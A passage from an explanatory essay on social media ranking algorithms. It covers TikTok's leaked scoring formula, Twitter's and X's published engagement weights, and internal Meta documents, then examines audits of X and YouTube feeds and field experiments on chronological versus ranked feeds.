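The engineers also saw that a simple sum scores each video as though the viewer watched nothing else. Someone who keeps seeing the same kind of video gets bored and closes the app, so the tenth is worth less than the first. They suggested subtracting points for a subject the user had already seen that day, and adding points for creators whose jokes depend on earlier videos if the user had watched them before. With terms like these, designers can account for a whole session without reinforcement learning.

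TikTok confirmed that the document was genuine and said the company had written it to explain the system to non-technical employees. The engineers warned that the real equation was much more complicated. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who read the document for the Times, found the method fairly ordinary and attributed TikTok's advantage to its large volume of data and to users who watch many short videos in quick succession.

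Court papers later described how TikTok judged a feature that might reduce viewing. Kentucky sued the company in 2024, and NPR read passages of the complaint that the state had failed to black out properly. TikTok had tested a tool that let teenagers set a daily limit, with a default of 60 minutes. Average use fell from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. The company measured the tool's success partly by whether press coverage improved public trust, and one project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent". TikTok replied that the complaint picked out misleading quotations and took old documents out of context.

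In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke EU law. The Commission said the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Under the leaked formula, the time minors spend watching a video at night would raise its score. TikTok called the Commission's account of its platform categorically false.

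### What Twitter published in 2023

Twitter, as X was then called, released much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, says the most useful part of the release was the ranking weights. Engineers change these too often to build them into the program, so Twitter had to publish them separately, in a README file that describes the ranking model. Narayanan knew of no other major social media platform that had published its ranking formula.

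The release confused some readers because "weights" can mean either the numbers a neural network learns in training or how much each factor counts. Twitter withheld the learned numbers, or "model weights". Social Media Today at first reported that Twitter had not disclosed how much each factor counts, and then had to add an update.

In the README, a like counted 0.5, a retweet 1, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the tweet's author then engaged with 75. Social Media Today lists the same values. Asking to see less, blocking and muting shared a single weight of −74, and reporting a tweet counted −369.

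By the README's numbers, a reply is worth 13.5 retweets, or 27 likes, but many summaries put it at 27 retweets. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) gave that figure within days of the release, and the press was still repeating it in 2026. Somebody may have confused likes with retweets, or the 27 may have come from the first version of the file. *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* (Landian News) reports that Twitter soon replaced the original weights, which its engineers said dated from before Musk bought the company.

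The ratio of 27 between the weights for replies and likes doesn't by itself show how much replies matter, because rare actions needed large weights to contribute as much as common ones. The README explains, though few summaries mention it, that Twitter's engineers originally set the weights so that each kind of engagement contributed about the same amount to the average score, and later adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics. If the average tweet has a 2.7% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, each contributes 0.0135 to the score. Doubling a tweet's chance of a reply then raises its score exactly as much as doubling its chance of a like. The formula could still reward quarrels, because some posts can easily double their chance of a reply by infuriating people.

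The code also contained goals unrelated to the reader's enjoyment. Messing found that it could double the score of a paying subscriber's tweets for people who did not follow the subscriber and quadruple it for those who did. Narayanan warns against reading this as double or quadruple the reach, because the effect of a score depends on how users respond, and only Twitter could test that effect.

Other code tracked how new features affected Musk's tweets and those of prominent Democrats and Republicans. According to Messing, Twitter fed these figures to the platform it had used to decide which features to launch. The figures did not raise anyone's score, but a company that refuses to launch anything that reduces its owner's figures can still end up with a feed that favours him. Twitter deleted this code after outsiders noticed it.

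### The Grok-based ranker

In January 2026 X published the code of a new system, which uses a neural network based on Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI. Social Media Today quotes Musk's claim that the algorithm had been "purely AI" since November. The old ranker relied on features that engineers had made by hand, such as statistics about an author or a user's past behaviour, but PPC Land (2026) reports that the new one has no such features. It takes in the sequence of posts a user has liked, answered or shared, and learns what in that history matters.

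The network still predicts the probabilities of 15 actions rather than directly selecting posts. X describes the final score as a weighted combination of these probabilities. Some ordinary rules remain, including one that lowers the score of repeated posts by the same author and another that adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

X's 2023 system and its new one both predict likes and replies. They differ in how they make their predictions and in some of the actions they predict. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes a doctoral researcher who mistakenly describes the change as a move from counting real likes and replies to predicting them.

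One of those actions is dwell time, the time a user spends on a post. Narayanan had praised Twitter in 2023 for apparently not counting pauses while scrolling, because people stop to look at trashy posts they would never choose to share. The 2023 formula did give credit when someone spent two minutes in a conversation, but they had to click to open it first. With dwell time, X has added a signal that users can give without meaning to.

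The January release left out the trained model, the training data and the ranking weights. Twitter had disclosed its weights three years earlier, but X said it excluded them "for security reasons". The advertising code, which Musk had promised, was also missing. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the published code was "redacted" and could not support an audit.

*Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that biases engineers once wrote into the code are now in the trained model, where readers of the code can't find them. The institute says the model has learned to favour right-wing and populist content because such content attracts so many reactions. That is plausible, but confirming it would require running the model or auditing the feed, since the code doesn't show what the model has learned.

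In May, X added a pipeline that runs the system from end to end, with new components for understanding content and handling ads. A far larger release followed in August. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that X says outside researchers have trained and run the scoring system themselves. This is a real advance on the January release, although a model trained on other data may rank posts quite differently from the one X uses. X still withholds its ad code and anything that might help people "game the system", according to Bell (2026) in *X is testing a tool*.

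The August release also included the ranking weights. The table compares them with the 2023 figures. The positive weights come from Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026), and the negative ones from Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
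| Copying the post's link | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74, with blocks and mutes | −43 |
| Mute the author | −74, as above | −59 |
| Block the author | −74, as above | −31 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Business Today gives following the author a weight of 8, while Hutchinson gives it a weight of 4. A weight of 4 is equivalent to eight likes, so Business Today probably mistook the number of likes for the weight. The same kind of mistake could have turned 27 likes into 27 retweets.

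The table alone can't establish that X now values replies less than half as much as before, because the new model may predict them at different rates. Without those rates, nobody can tell how much each row adds to a typical score. The negative weights can make the ranking very sensitive to dislike. A 10% chance of a like adds 0.05 to a post's score, and a rise of only 0.12 percentage points in the chance of "not interested" cancels that increase.

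Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by December. The weight on a like had also risen, to 0.708, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to 79, although Mick presents the change as a heavier penalty. His readings have not been checked.

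Mick also found that X had begun labelling posts written to attract replies. According to X's description, predicted replies no longer count towards such a post's score, though he could not confirm that the last switch was on. X had already acknowledged a problem with replies. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that X's former head of product responded to a study that found the feed favoured posts at odds with users' own values. He said that people who replied angrily to posts had been shown more like them, and that X had since changed the reply predictor. The label is an attempt to correct the proxy manually and, like YouTube's demotion of borderline videos, it depends on another model to recognise the posts.

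### Reels, and targets for time spent

In March 2026 the BBC reported on internal research about Reels, the short videos that Instagram launched in 2020 to compete with TikTok. Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, shared a paper that compared Reels with Instagram's main feed. The News International's *Inside TikTok-Meta algorithm war* (2026) reports that bullying and harassment were 75% more common on Reels, hate speech 19% more common, and violence or incitement 7% more common. An engineer also told the BBC that senior managers had instructed him to let more harmful content, including conspiracy theories, into feeds so that Meta could keep up with TikTok.

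Meta denied the claims and pointed to its safety policies and its accounts for teenagers, which give parents more control.

The percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying rates. A 75% increase could mean a rise from 4 to 7 posts in 10,000 or from 4 to 7 in 100. Reels also differs from the main feed in ways other than ranking. It shows people more videos by strangers, and Motyl said that Meta launched it without sufficient safeguards. The comparison therefore supports his complaint about the launch better than any claim about the ranking objective.

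According to another internal study, Meta's algorithms offered creators a "path that maximizes profits at the expense of their audience's wellbeing", and the financial incentives did not appear to match the company's mission of bringing the world closer together.

Lawsuits have also revealed targets that Zuckerberg set himself. In February 2026 he testified in Los Angeles in a case about harm to a young user. Reuters reported that the plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to increase time spent by double-digit percentages. He answered that Meta had once had such goals but had since changed its approach. Such targets show what managers wanted at the time but not the weights engineers used to pursue them, and the emails are too old to be good evidence about a ranking system in 2026.

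These documents are not a random sample. Haugen copied files that worried her, reporters quoted the most striking passages, and lawyers choose exhibits to win. The documents can prove that a weight was five, or that an employee raised a warning and a manager turned it down, but not how often managers accepted such warnings, since a problem fixed quietly in a week is unlikely to reach a newspaper. An employee's claim that the ranking caused some harm is only as good as the analysis behind it, which outsiders can seldom read.

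### Who was the objective for?

Russell treats social media as a case of machines given the wrong objective. On this view, the companies should have chosen a better objective than clicks, the software optimised for clicks as designed, and the remedy is the technical one of finding a better objective. Haugen offered another explanation on the CBS programme 60 Minutes in 2021. She said Facebook knew that a safer algorithm would lead people to spend less time on the site and click on fewer advertisements. If she is right, the system was working well enough for its owner, and a better way of specifying objectives would only help the company get more of what it already wanted.

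A company can profit from a ranking that spreads anger without intending to spread it. Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to think that Facebook pushes angry content for profit, because advertisers don't want to appear beside it. His argument is reasonable, but it only addresses whether Facebook spreads anger on purpose.

The angry reaction fits Russell's explanation better. The weight Facebook gave it made feeds worse, and Facebook measured no loss of activity when it removed the weight. Managers had kept it for years because they were reluctant to treat one emotion differently from another, which looks more like caution or inertia than greed.

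A different Facebook experiment supports Haugen. Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel (2020) described it in the New York Times' *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*. Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, trained a model to predict their answers, and ranked posts lower in the feed if the model predicted "bad". Users saw fewer such posts, but they also opened Facebook less often. The team wrote that the results were good except for the decrease in sessions, and tried again. The version Facebook approved demoted those posts less strongly, so users saw more of them, and sessions did not fall.

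In that case the engineers had a measure of what users thought was bad, and a model they could use to act on it. A rule about sessions, which the company could have relaxed, blocked the stronger version. Stepanov's account of the reshare proposal describes a similar rule about MSI. Both explanations can therefore be right about the same company. Engineers can repair a bad proxy without much resistance when the repair doesn't hurt the company, but when it does, the company's own interests decide whether the repair goes ahead.

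Neither case proves that users would have been better off with the alternative. People who opened Facebook less often may have escaped a habit, or they may have missed news from their friends. An engineer who works on Netflix's recommender raised this difficulty in an online discussion about why recommenders are not "aligned" with their users. He did not know what "aligned" meant in practice, because nobody had said how to measure it. He argued that people would surely prefer Netflix's suggestions to random ones, so the system was already aligned in that basic sense, and that without a measurement he couldn't tell whether a change was progress.

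Others in the discussion doubted even the basic sense. One had been trying to switch off YouTube's recommendations because they made him watch more than he wanted. As a minimal test, he proposed asking whether the user is better off because the recommender exists. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random suggestions would. Another participant suggested surveys, for example of whether the people who feel that Netflix improves their lives are the ones whom autoplay keeps watching.

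The engineer replied that few members rate anything, and that members say they want things like uplifting documentaries but watch reality television. He did not see how to interpret the result if Netflix served the documentaries and more people cancelled. He also thought Netflix had less reason than most to keep people watching, because it earns money from subscriptions rather than hours watched. That does distinguish it from a service that sells advertising by the view. But a subscription shows only that a member finds the service worth the monthly price, and someone who would have been happier with half as many episodes pays the same.

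## Audits and surveys of what feeds show

Outsiders can learn about a feed without the company's documents or cooperation by recording what the ranking shows people, comparing it with another feed, and asking the same people what they think of both. Researchers call this an audit. They say a ranking amplifies a kind of post if such posts appear more often in the ranked feed than in the comparison feed, so any claim about amplification depends on which comparison feed they chose.

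### Ranked tweets against the newest tweets

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, the month before Twitter published its ranking weights. Participants installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their ranked feed and covered the page so that they couldn't read the tweets yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each participant followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order.

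For each tweet, participants said which emotions the author expressed, which they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also judged how far the tweet leaned left or right and whether it expressed hostility towards the opposing political side (out-group animosity).

Earlier researchers had found that emotional tweets get more engagement, but that could be because people choose to follow emotional accounts. Comparing each person's ranked feed with a chronological feed of the newest tweets from the accounts they follow largely rules out this explanation. The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers varied from tweet to tweet in the chronological feed. A positive number means the ranked feed had more of what was measured.

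| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | 0.06 | −0.18 |

Ranked tweets also expressed more out-group animosity and were more partisan, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt worse about the opposing side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

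These differences are moderate. If the ratings followed a bell curve with the same spread in both feeds, a tweet picked at random from the ranked feed would be angrier than one picked at random from the chronological feed about 63% of the time. For out-group animosity, the figure would be 57%. No difference would be 50%.

Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, because companies keep the versions that bring people back. But readers reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey. The researchers had published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, so they could not omit the failed prediction unnoticed. They also used the language model GPT-4 to label the tweets' emotions, political leaning and animosity, and got similar results.

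Users slightly preferred the tweets in the ranked feed overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. On politics, people's behaviour therefore conflicted with their stated preferences, though the ranking may have served them reasonably well on everything else.

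The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the ranking formula. Twitter's ranked feed also included tweets from accounts that people did not follow, and some of the extra anger may have come from those tweets. Participants also had to read every tweet, whereas on Twitter they could have scrolled past the angry ones. They were younger than American Twitter users overall, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43% in a national survey from 2020.

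### A feed built from users' answers

Milli and colleagues used the same answers to build a third feed. Each participant had rated about twenty different tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see others like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not want to. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up her stated-preference feed, with ties broken at random.

This feed was happier than Twitter's ranked feed and contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and out-group animosity. But almost all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The reduction in animosity came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. For example, a Democrat who says they want tweets mocking Republicans but not tweets mocking Democrats gets a less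 hostile feed in which most of the remaining hostility is aimed at Republicans.

The stated-preference feed therefore has its own drawback, because it may show people more political content they already agree with. Readers' feelings about either side afterwards also did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's ranking.

Milli and colleagues contrast this with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. That study found that ranking by engagement showed people more from their own racial or religious group, and that ranking by stated preference showed them less. Agan and colleagues argued that engagement picks up quick, automatic biases. If both results are right, the preference for one's own political side is at least partly deliberate, and asking people to reflect won't remove it.

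When several tweets had the same score, Milli and colleagues chose those without out-group animosity instead of choosing at random. This small change greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. Ties are common because there are only three possible scores, so the rule for breaking them strongly affects what the feed shows. However, the rule adds a goal that the participants did not state.

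All of these results come from re-ordering about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A user might have welcomed a polite tweet from an opponent if her twenty had included one. A platform choosing from thousands of tweets could find more such tweets, or many that flatter her.

### Values on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, asked people about their values instead of their opinion of each post. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants ranked the importance of 19 basic values from a standard psychological list, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. A browser extension collected their "For You" feed, which X ranks, and their "Following" feed. A language model trained on human judgements then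 labelled the values each post expressed.

To measure amplification, the researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the For You feed. They used only posts from followed accounts, which avoids the problem of strangers' posts in the Twitter study. They then calculated a rank correlation for each person, which is 1 if the feed amplifies values in the same order that the person ranks them by importance, and −1 if the order is exactly reversed.

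People followed accounts that broadly matched their values, with an average correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. The posts that X amplified conflicted slightly with their values, with an average correlation of −0.150.

| Correlation with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values X amplified, in a repeat study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
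| Values people thought X amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The mismatch for Democrats appeared in both studies. For Republicans, the correlation was close to zero in both studies and changed sign between them, so these results don't show much of a mismatch. People of both parties thought X served their values better than it did.

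X tended to amplify posts about obeying rules, security and tradition, and to demote posts about caring, dependability and concern for everyone. This could explain part of the party gap. If Republicans on average give tradition and security higher priority, a ranking that favoured those values would match theirs better even if it treated every user identically.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats replied slightly more to posts that conflicted with theirs. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet X had given a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with a post she dislikes could therefore cause the system to show her more such posts, which she would argue with too.

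The evidence for this feedback loop is thin. The researchers had only 961 interactions with labelled posts, from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the finding rests on about 65 replies from both parties combined. They also cite the reply weight Twitter published in 2023, which doesn't by itself show how much replies matter and may have changed by autumn 2024. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs an experimental test.

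Some accounts of the study make claims that its data do not support. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), from the institute that helped fund the study, says that users engage more with content they disagree with than with content they agree with. The study's likes and reposts, which make up the great majority of interactions, show the opposite.

### X's reply

The day after the study appeared, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded in a post on X, quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He wrote that the finding was "no longer true" because in July X had boosted the predicted reply fifteenfold for posts from friends. He said this had reduced ragebait, or posts that provoke angry reactions, about tenfold.

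Bier also confirmed that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait. He had worked with the system and had little reason to invent a fault in it, so his statement is better evidence for the feedback loop than 65 replies, though it does not explain why Democrats fared worse.

The tenfold reduction is harder to accept because Bier gave no data or definition of ragebait, and nobody appears to have tested the claim independently. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reports that in July he announced a "small tweak" to make posts more visible between people who follow each other, which is probably the same change. Digital Trends' *X is teaching its AI algorithm something social networks once understood* reports that X did not disclose at the time how large the boost was or how it would measure success. Mick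 reported in December that a reply between people who follow each other was worth 20 points. This supports Bier's statement that X made such a change, but not his account of its effect.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a reply has a weight of 5, and that a user has a 0.5% chance of replying to a friend's post and a 3% chance of replying to a stranger's infuriating post. Replies then add 0.025 to the friend's score and 0.15 to the stranger's. The boost raises the friend's score to 0.375. The stranger's post keeps the same score and moves down the feed only because friends' posts overtake it. Someone whose friends post little would see less improvement, and friends' infuriating posts would also get the boost.

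Researchers could check the claim by repeating the 2024 study with feeds collected after July 2026. They would also need a measure of ragebait that doesn't depend on X's own classifiers.

### Does YouTube lead people to extreme videos?

In the best-known audits, researchers tested whether YouTube's recommendations lead people from moderate videos to extreme ones. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suggested in 2018 that they did, because more extreme videos kept people watching. Researchers have since reached conflicting conclusions, largely because they measured different things. Their results describe YouTube between about 2019 and 2023 and are not a guide to the current system.

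Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, compared mainstream media with three other groups across 349 channels: the Intellectual Dark Web, a loose set of commentators on controversial subjects; the Alt-lite, activists who flirt with white-supremacist ideas but deny holding them; and the Alt-right, who promote ideas such as a white ethnostate. Using more than 72 million comments, they found that people who first commented only on the two milder groups' videos consistently moved on to commenting on Alt-right videos, and made up a significant share of the Alt-right's commenters. This movement was much weaker among people who started on mainstream media channels.

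The comments show that some people moved, but not how they found the Alt-right channels. They might have followed a recommendation, a link on another site or a guest from a podcast they liked. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than 2 million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer clicking through them. The viewer could easily get from the Intellectual Dark Web to the Alt-lite, but could reach the Alt-right only through recommended channels, not recommended videos. The collected recommendations did not depend on anyone's viewing history, so the simulation could miss what YouTube recommended to people who had already watched many such videos.

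In the same year Ledwich and Zaitsev, who also collected recommendations without a viewing history, concluded that YouTube tended to favour mainstream media over fringe channels. *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of studies of problematic content on YouTube, found that most had ignored personalisation. That omission can change the results. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* compared real users with two common substitutes for them, a browser with no history and YouTube's data service for programmers. Real users who searched for anti-vaccine content got more pro-vaccine videos and fewer irrelevant ones than the substitutes did.

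In 2021, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues examined records of what people had browsed. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) recounts that they found most viewers of extreme videos had gone to them directly or followed links from other sites, rather than arriving through recommendations. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues recorded people's viewing with a browser plug-in and also found that people reached such videos mainly through subscriptions and outside links.

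Browsing records show what real people watch, but they can understate the influence of recommendations. Suppose someone discovers an extremist channel through one recommendation, subscribes, and then watches a hundred more of its videos. The records show one visit from a recommendation and a hundred from a subscription, even though the person might not have watched those hundred videos without the recommendation.

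They also mix the system's behaviour with the viewer's. Hosseinmardi and colleagues later tried to separate the two with "counterfactual bots". These programs first watch the same videos as a real person, then follow recommendations by a fixed rule while the person keeps choosing freely. If the person's later viewing is more partisan than the bot's, her own choices account for the difference. On average the bots' viewing was less partisan, and the researchers concluded that since 2019 people's preferences had mattered more than YouTube's recommendations. The comparison leaves out any effect that earlier recommendations may have had on the person's preferences before the bot took over.

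*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 automated accounts, called sock puppets. Each account watched 100 videos of one political leaning for 30 seconds apiece to build a viewing history, then followed a trail of up to 20 recommendations. The researchers scored each video from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right) according to which politicians and commentators its Twitter audience followed.

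YouTube mostly recommended videos that matched the account's politics. The first video on the homepage was very right for 65.5% of the very-right accounts and very left for 58% of the very-left ones. Following the recommendations from video to video hardly made the videos more extreme. The average ideology score moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left ones.

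Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic. These became more common along the trail, especially for very-right accounts. They never exceeded 2.5% of recommendations, yet over 32% of all accounts, and up to 40% of the very-right ones, came across at least one. Both figures can be correct because small chances add up over many videos. If each of 20 videos has a 2.5% chance of coming from such a channel, about 40% of viewers will see at least one. The same results can therefore seem reassuring or worrying depending on which figure is reported.

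The channels counted as "problematic" also vary widely. The lists include white-supremacist, QAnon, socialist and religious conservative channels, as well as those of the Intellectual Dark Web, a category in which Horta Ribeiro and colleagues placed Joe Rogan's podcast. More recommendations of Rogan would raise the total in the same way as more recommendations of white supremacists.

Even the direction of any political bias depends on the audit's design. Haroon and colleagues' centrist accounts were shown a right-wing or very right-wing video first 44% of the time and a centrist one first 30% of the time. Another 2023 audit used 360 bots divided among six political groups and reached the conclusion in its title, *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*.

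None of these methods measures how the videos affect viewers' opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* tested this by letting people choose up to five videos in a row, each from a set of four. Some people got three options from the same side as the last video, and others got two from each side. The more one-sided menus had little effect on polarisation over a short session, but the experiment doesn't show what a year of them would do.

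### Audits that go out of date

Audits of YouTube are still appearing, often long after the events they describe. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) examines YouTube's news recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign. Between the campaign and the paper's publication, YouTube began adapting a large language model to make recommendations.

Researchers have also audited TikTok, for example in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026). *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier audits of the service were hard to reproduce and that their findings held only for a short time. An audit may fail to reproduce because the original result was wrong or because TikTok has since changed its system. Auditors normally cannot tell which, because they cannot access the old version.

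Running the same audit every month would let auditors match a sudden change in the results with a change the company had announced. Bier's claim about July 2026 would be much easier to assess if somebody had been recording the same measure of ragebait since the spring.

### The ranking or the supply of posts

An audit can find a pattern in a feed without showing what caused it. The ranking objective may favour certain posts, or there may be more of them to rank. Epstein told 404 Media that X's Democratic users might see more posts that conflict with their values because there is more right-wing content on X, or because Democrats engage more with posts they disagree with. He did not want to guess which explanation was right.

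Suppose 100 posts are available for a user's feed, 70 right-wing and 30 left-wing, and both kinds are equally engaging. A ranking based only on engagement will on average fill ten places with seven right-wing posts and three left-wing ones. An auditor who expects an even split will report a strong bias to the right, while one who compares the feed with the available posts will report none. If right-wing posts instead drew more replies and filled nine of the ten places, the supply of posts would explain seven of those places and the ranking's objective would explain the other two.

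The audit *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* attempted this kind of separation. Its bots received feeds that leaned towards Republican content. To check whether the popularity of Republican videos and channels could explain this lean, the researchers calculated what the bots would have seen if TikTok had recommended videos based only on public counts such as views, likes, shares, comments and followers. They compared the predicted lean with the actual one.

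This is a sensible test, but the public engagement counts differ from the figures TikTok uses to rank videos. Its leaked formula includes each user's expected viewing time, which outsiders cannot see. If Republican videos held people's attention for longer without getting more likes, they would do better than the public counts predict, even if nobody at TikTok had favoured a party. The public counts also partly reflect past recommendations, since a video that TikTok promotes collects more views.

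Studies that compare a ranked feed with a chronological feed from the same followed accounts avoid the simplest supply problem. But over months, ranking also affects whom people follow, since they tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, and it affects what those accounts post if creators learn what gets promoted. As Milli and colleagues point out, the chronological feed then comes to contain more of the material that ranking promotes. An audit would find a smaller difference between the two feeds, even though ranking had made the posts in both angrier.

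Even when the supply of posts is held constant, an outsider can't easily tell which part of the objective caused the amplification. X might have amplified posts because of the reply weight, the weight on another action or errors in the model's predictions. X could test the effect of the reply weight by lowering it for a random group of users and changing nothing else, but an auditor with a browser extension can only look for patterns consistent with a particular explanation.

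### Is the stated preference the truer one?

In both the Twitter and the X studies, the feed falls short when judged against what people say about themselves. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more, because what people say may not predict what they do and may reflect what they think a researcher wants to hear. A participant who says she doesn't want angry political tweets may be reporting a considered wish or describing the person she would like to be. She may also dislike a tweet but find it useful to know what her opponents are saying.

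*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that participants clearly distinguished content that draws engagement from content that an ideal feed should prioritise. But their choices partly reflected concerns about what other people ought to see. Such answers may therefore be a better guide to what would benefit society than to what the participants themselves would be glad to read.

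The same participants judged a feed as a whole and weighed qualities such as trustworthiness, relevance and balance against each other. Asking about tweets one at a time can't capture such judgements. Someone who wants one article a day about a distant war may answer yes to all ten that a survey shows her, and a feed built from those answers would contain all ten.

The values measured in the X study are even less direct evidence of how users judge their feeds. Suppose a woman who cares deeply about nature sees a post mocking a conservation law and replies to explain why the post is wrong. Epstein and colleagues' method counts this as an interaction with a post that goes against her values, although she replied because of them. She may regard the argument as a duty, or wish she had never seen the post. The correlation is the same in either case, and researchers could distinguish them only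 by asking her about the post, as the Twitter study asked its participants.

Such a feed would differ greatly from the current one. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found no correlation between the order of posts in people's existing feeds and the order their chosen values would give. This doesn't show that the second order is better. Epstein warned 404 Media that feeds based on values could become echo chambers, where people see only posts that reflect values they already hold. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, told Stanford HAI that feeds should neither reward confrontation nor "obsequiously feed us only content we agree with". That is his own view, and a feed that followed it would override the stated preference of a user who wanted complete agreement.

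Some evidence favours asking people what they would ideally want. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted to read with ones based on what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to follow the recommendations based on their actual preferences, and enjoyed the reading more. But they felt their time was better spent with those based on their ideal preferences, and were more willing to pay for that service and use it again.

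The timing of a survey question can matter as much as its wording. Someone might say before breakfast that she wants twenty minutes of news, at midnight that she wants another video, and the next morning that she regrets watching it. All three are stated preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that the plan she made before opening the app reflects her real interests, but a survey designer has to choose when to ask, and that choice can change which feed appears to serve her best.

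## Field experiments on existing ranking algorithms

To measure how a feed affects people, researchers randomly assign some users to a different feed and later compare them with users who kept the old one. Asking users what they think of the feed doesn't reveal these effects. In the experiments below, researchers left the platform's ranking objective unchanged and varied whether users got the ranked feed, whether they could see everything in it, or how high it placed one kind of video.

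### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports a large experiment run with Meta. For three months around the 2020 US presidential election, some volunteers on Facebook and Instagram got a chronological feed while others kept the ranked one.

People on the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. The researchers detected no difference between the groups in political knowledge, opinions on issues or affective polarization (the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the opposing one). Another experiment from the same collaboration removed reshared posts from people's feeds. This reduced the political news they saw but again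 had no detectable effect on their opinions.

Michael Wagner, who observed the project as an independent rapporteur, criticised Meta's part in the research as "independence by permission". In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues objected that Meta had changed its ranking during the study through emergency measures meant to limit misinformation around the election.

If Meta was limiting misinformation in the ranked feed, the study compared the chronological feed with a ranking that showed less misinformation than usual. That could explain why the chronological feed contained more content from untrustworthy sources. It would also leave open whether Meta's ordinary ranking would have affected people's attitudes more.

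Another limit of the result, unrelated to Meta's conduct, is that most volunteers had used ranked feeds for years, since these were the default on both platforms. The experiment could therefore show the effects of removing ranking, but not those of introducing it.

### Switching X's ranked feed on and off

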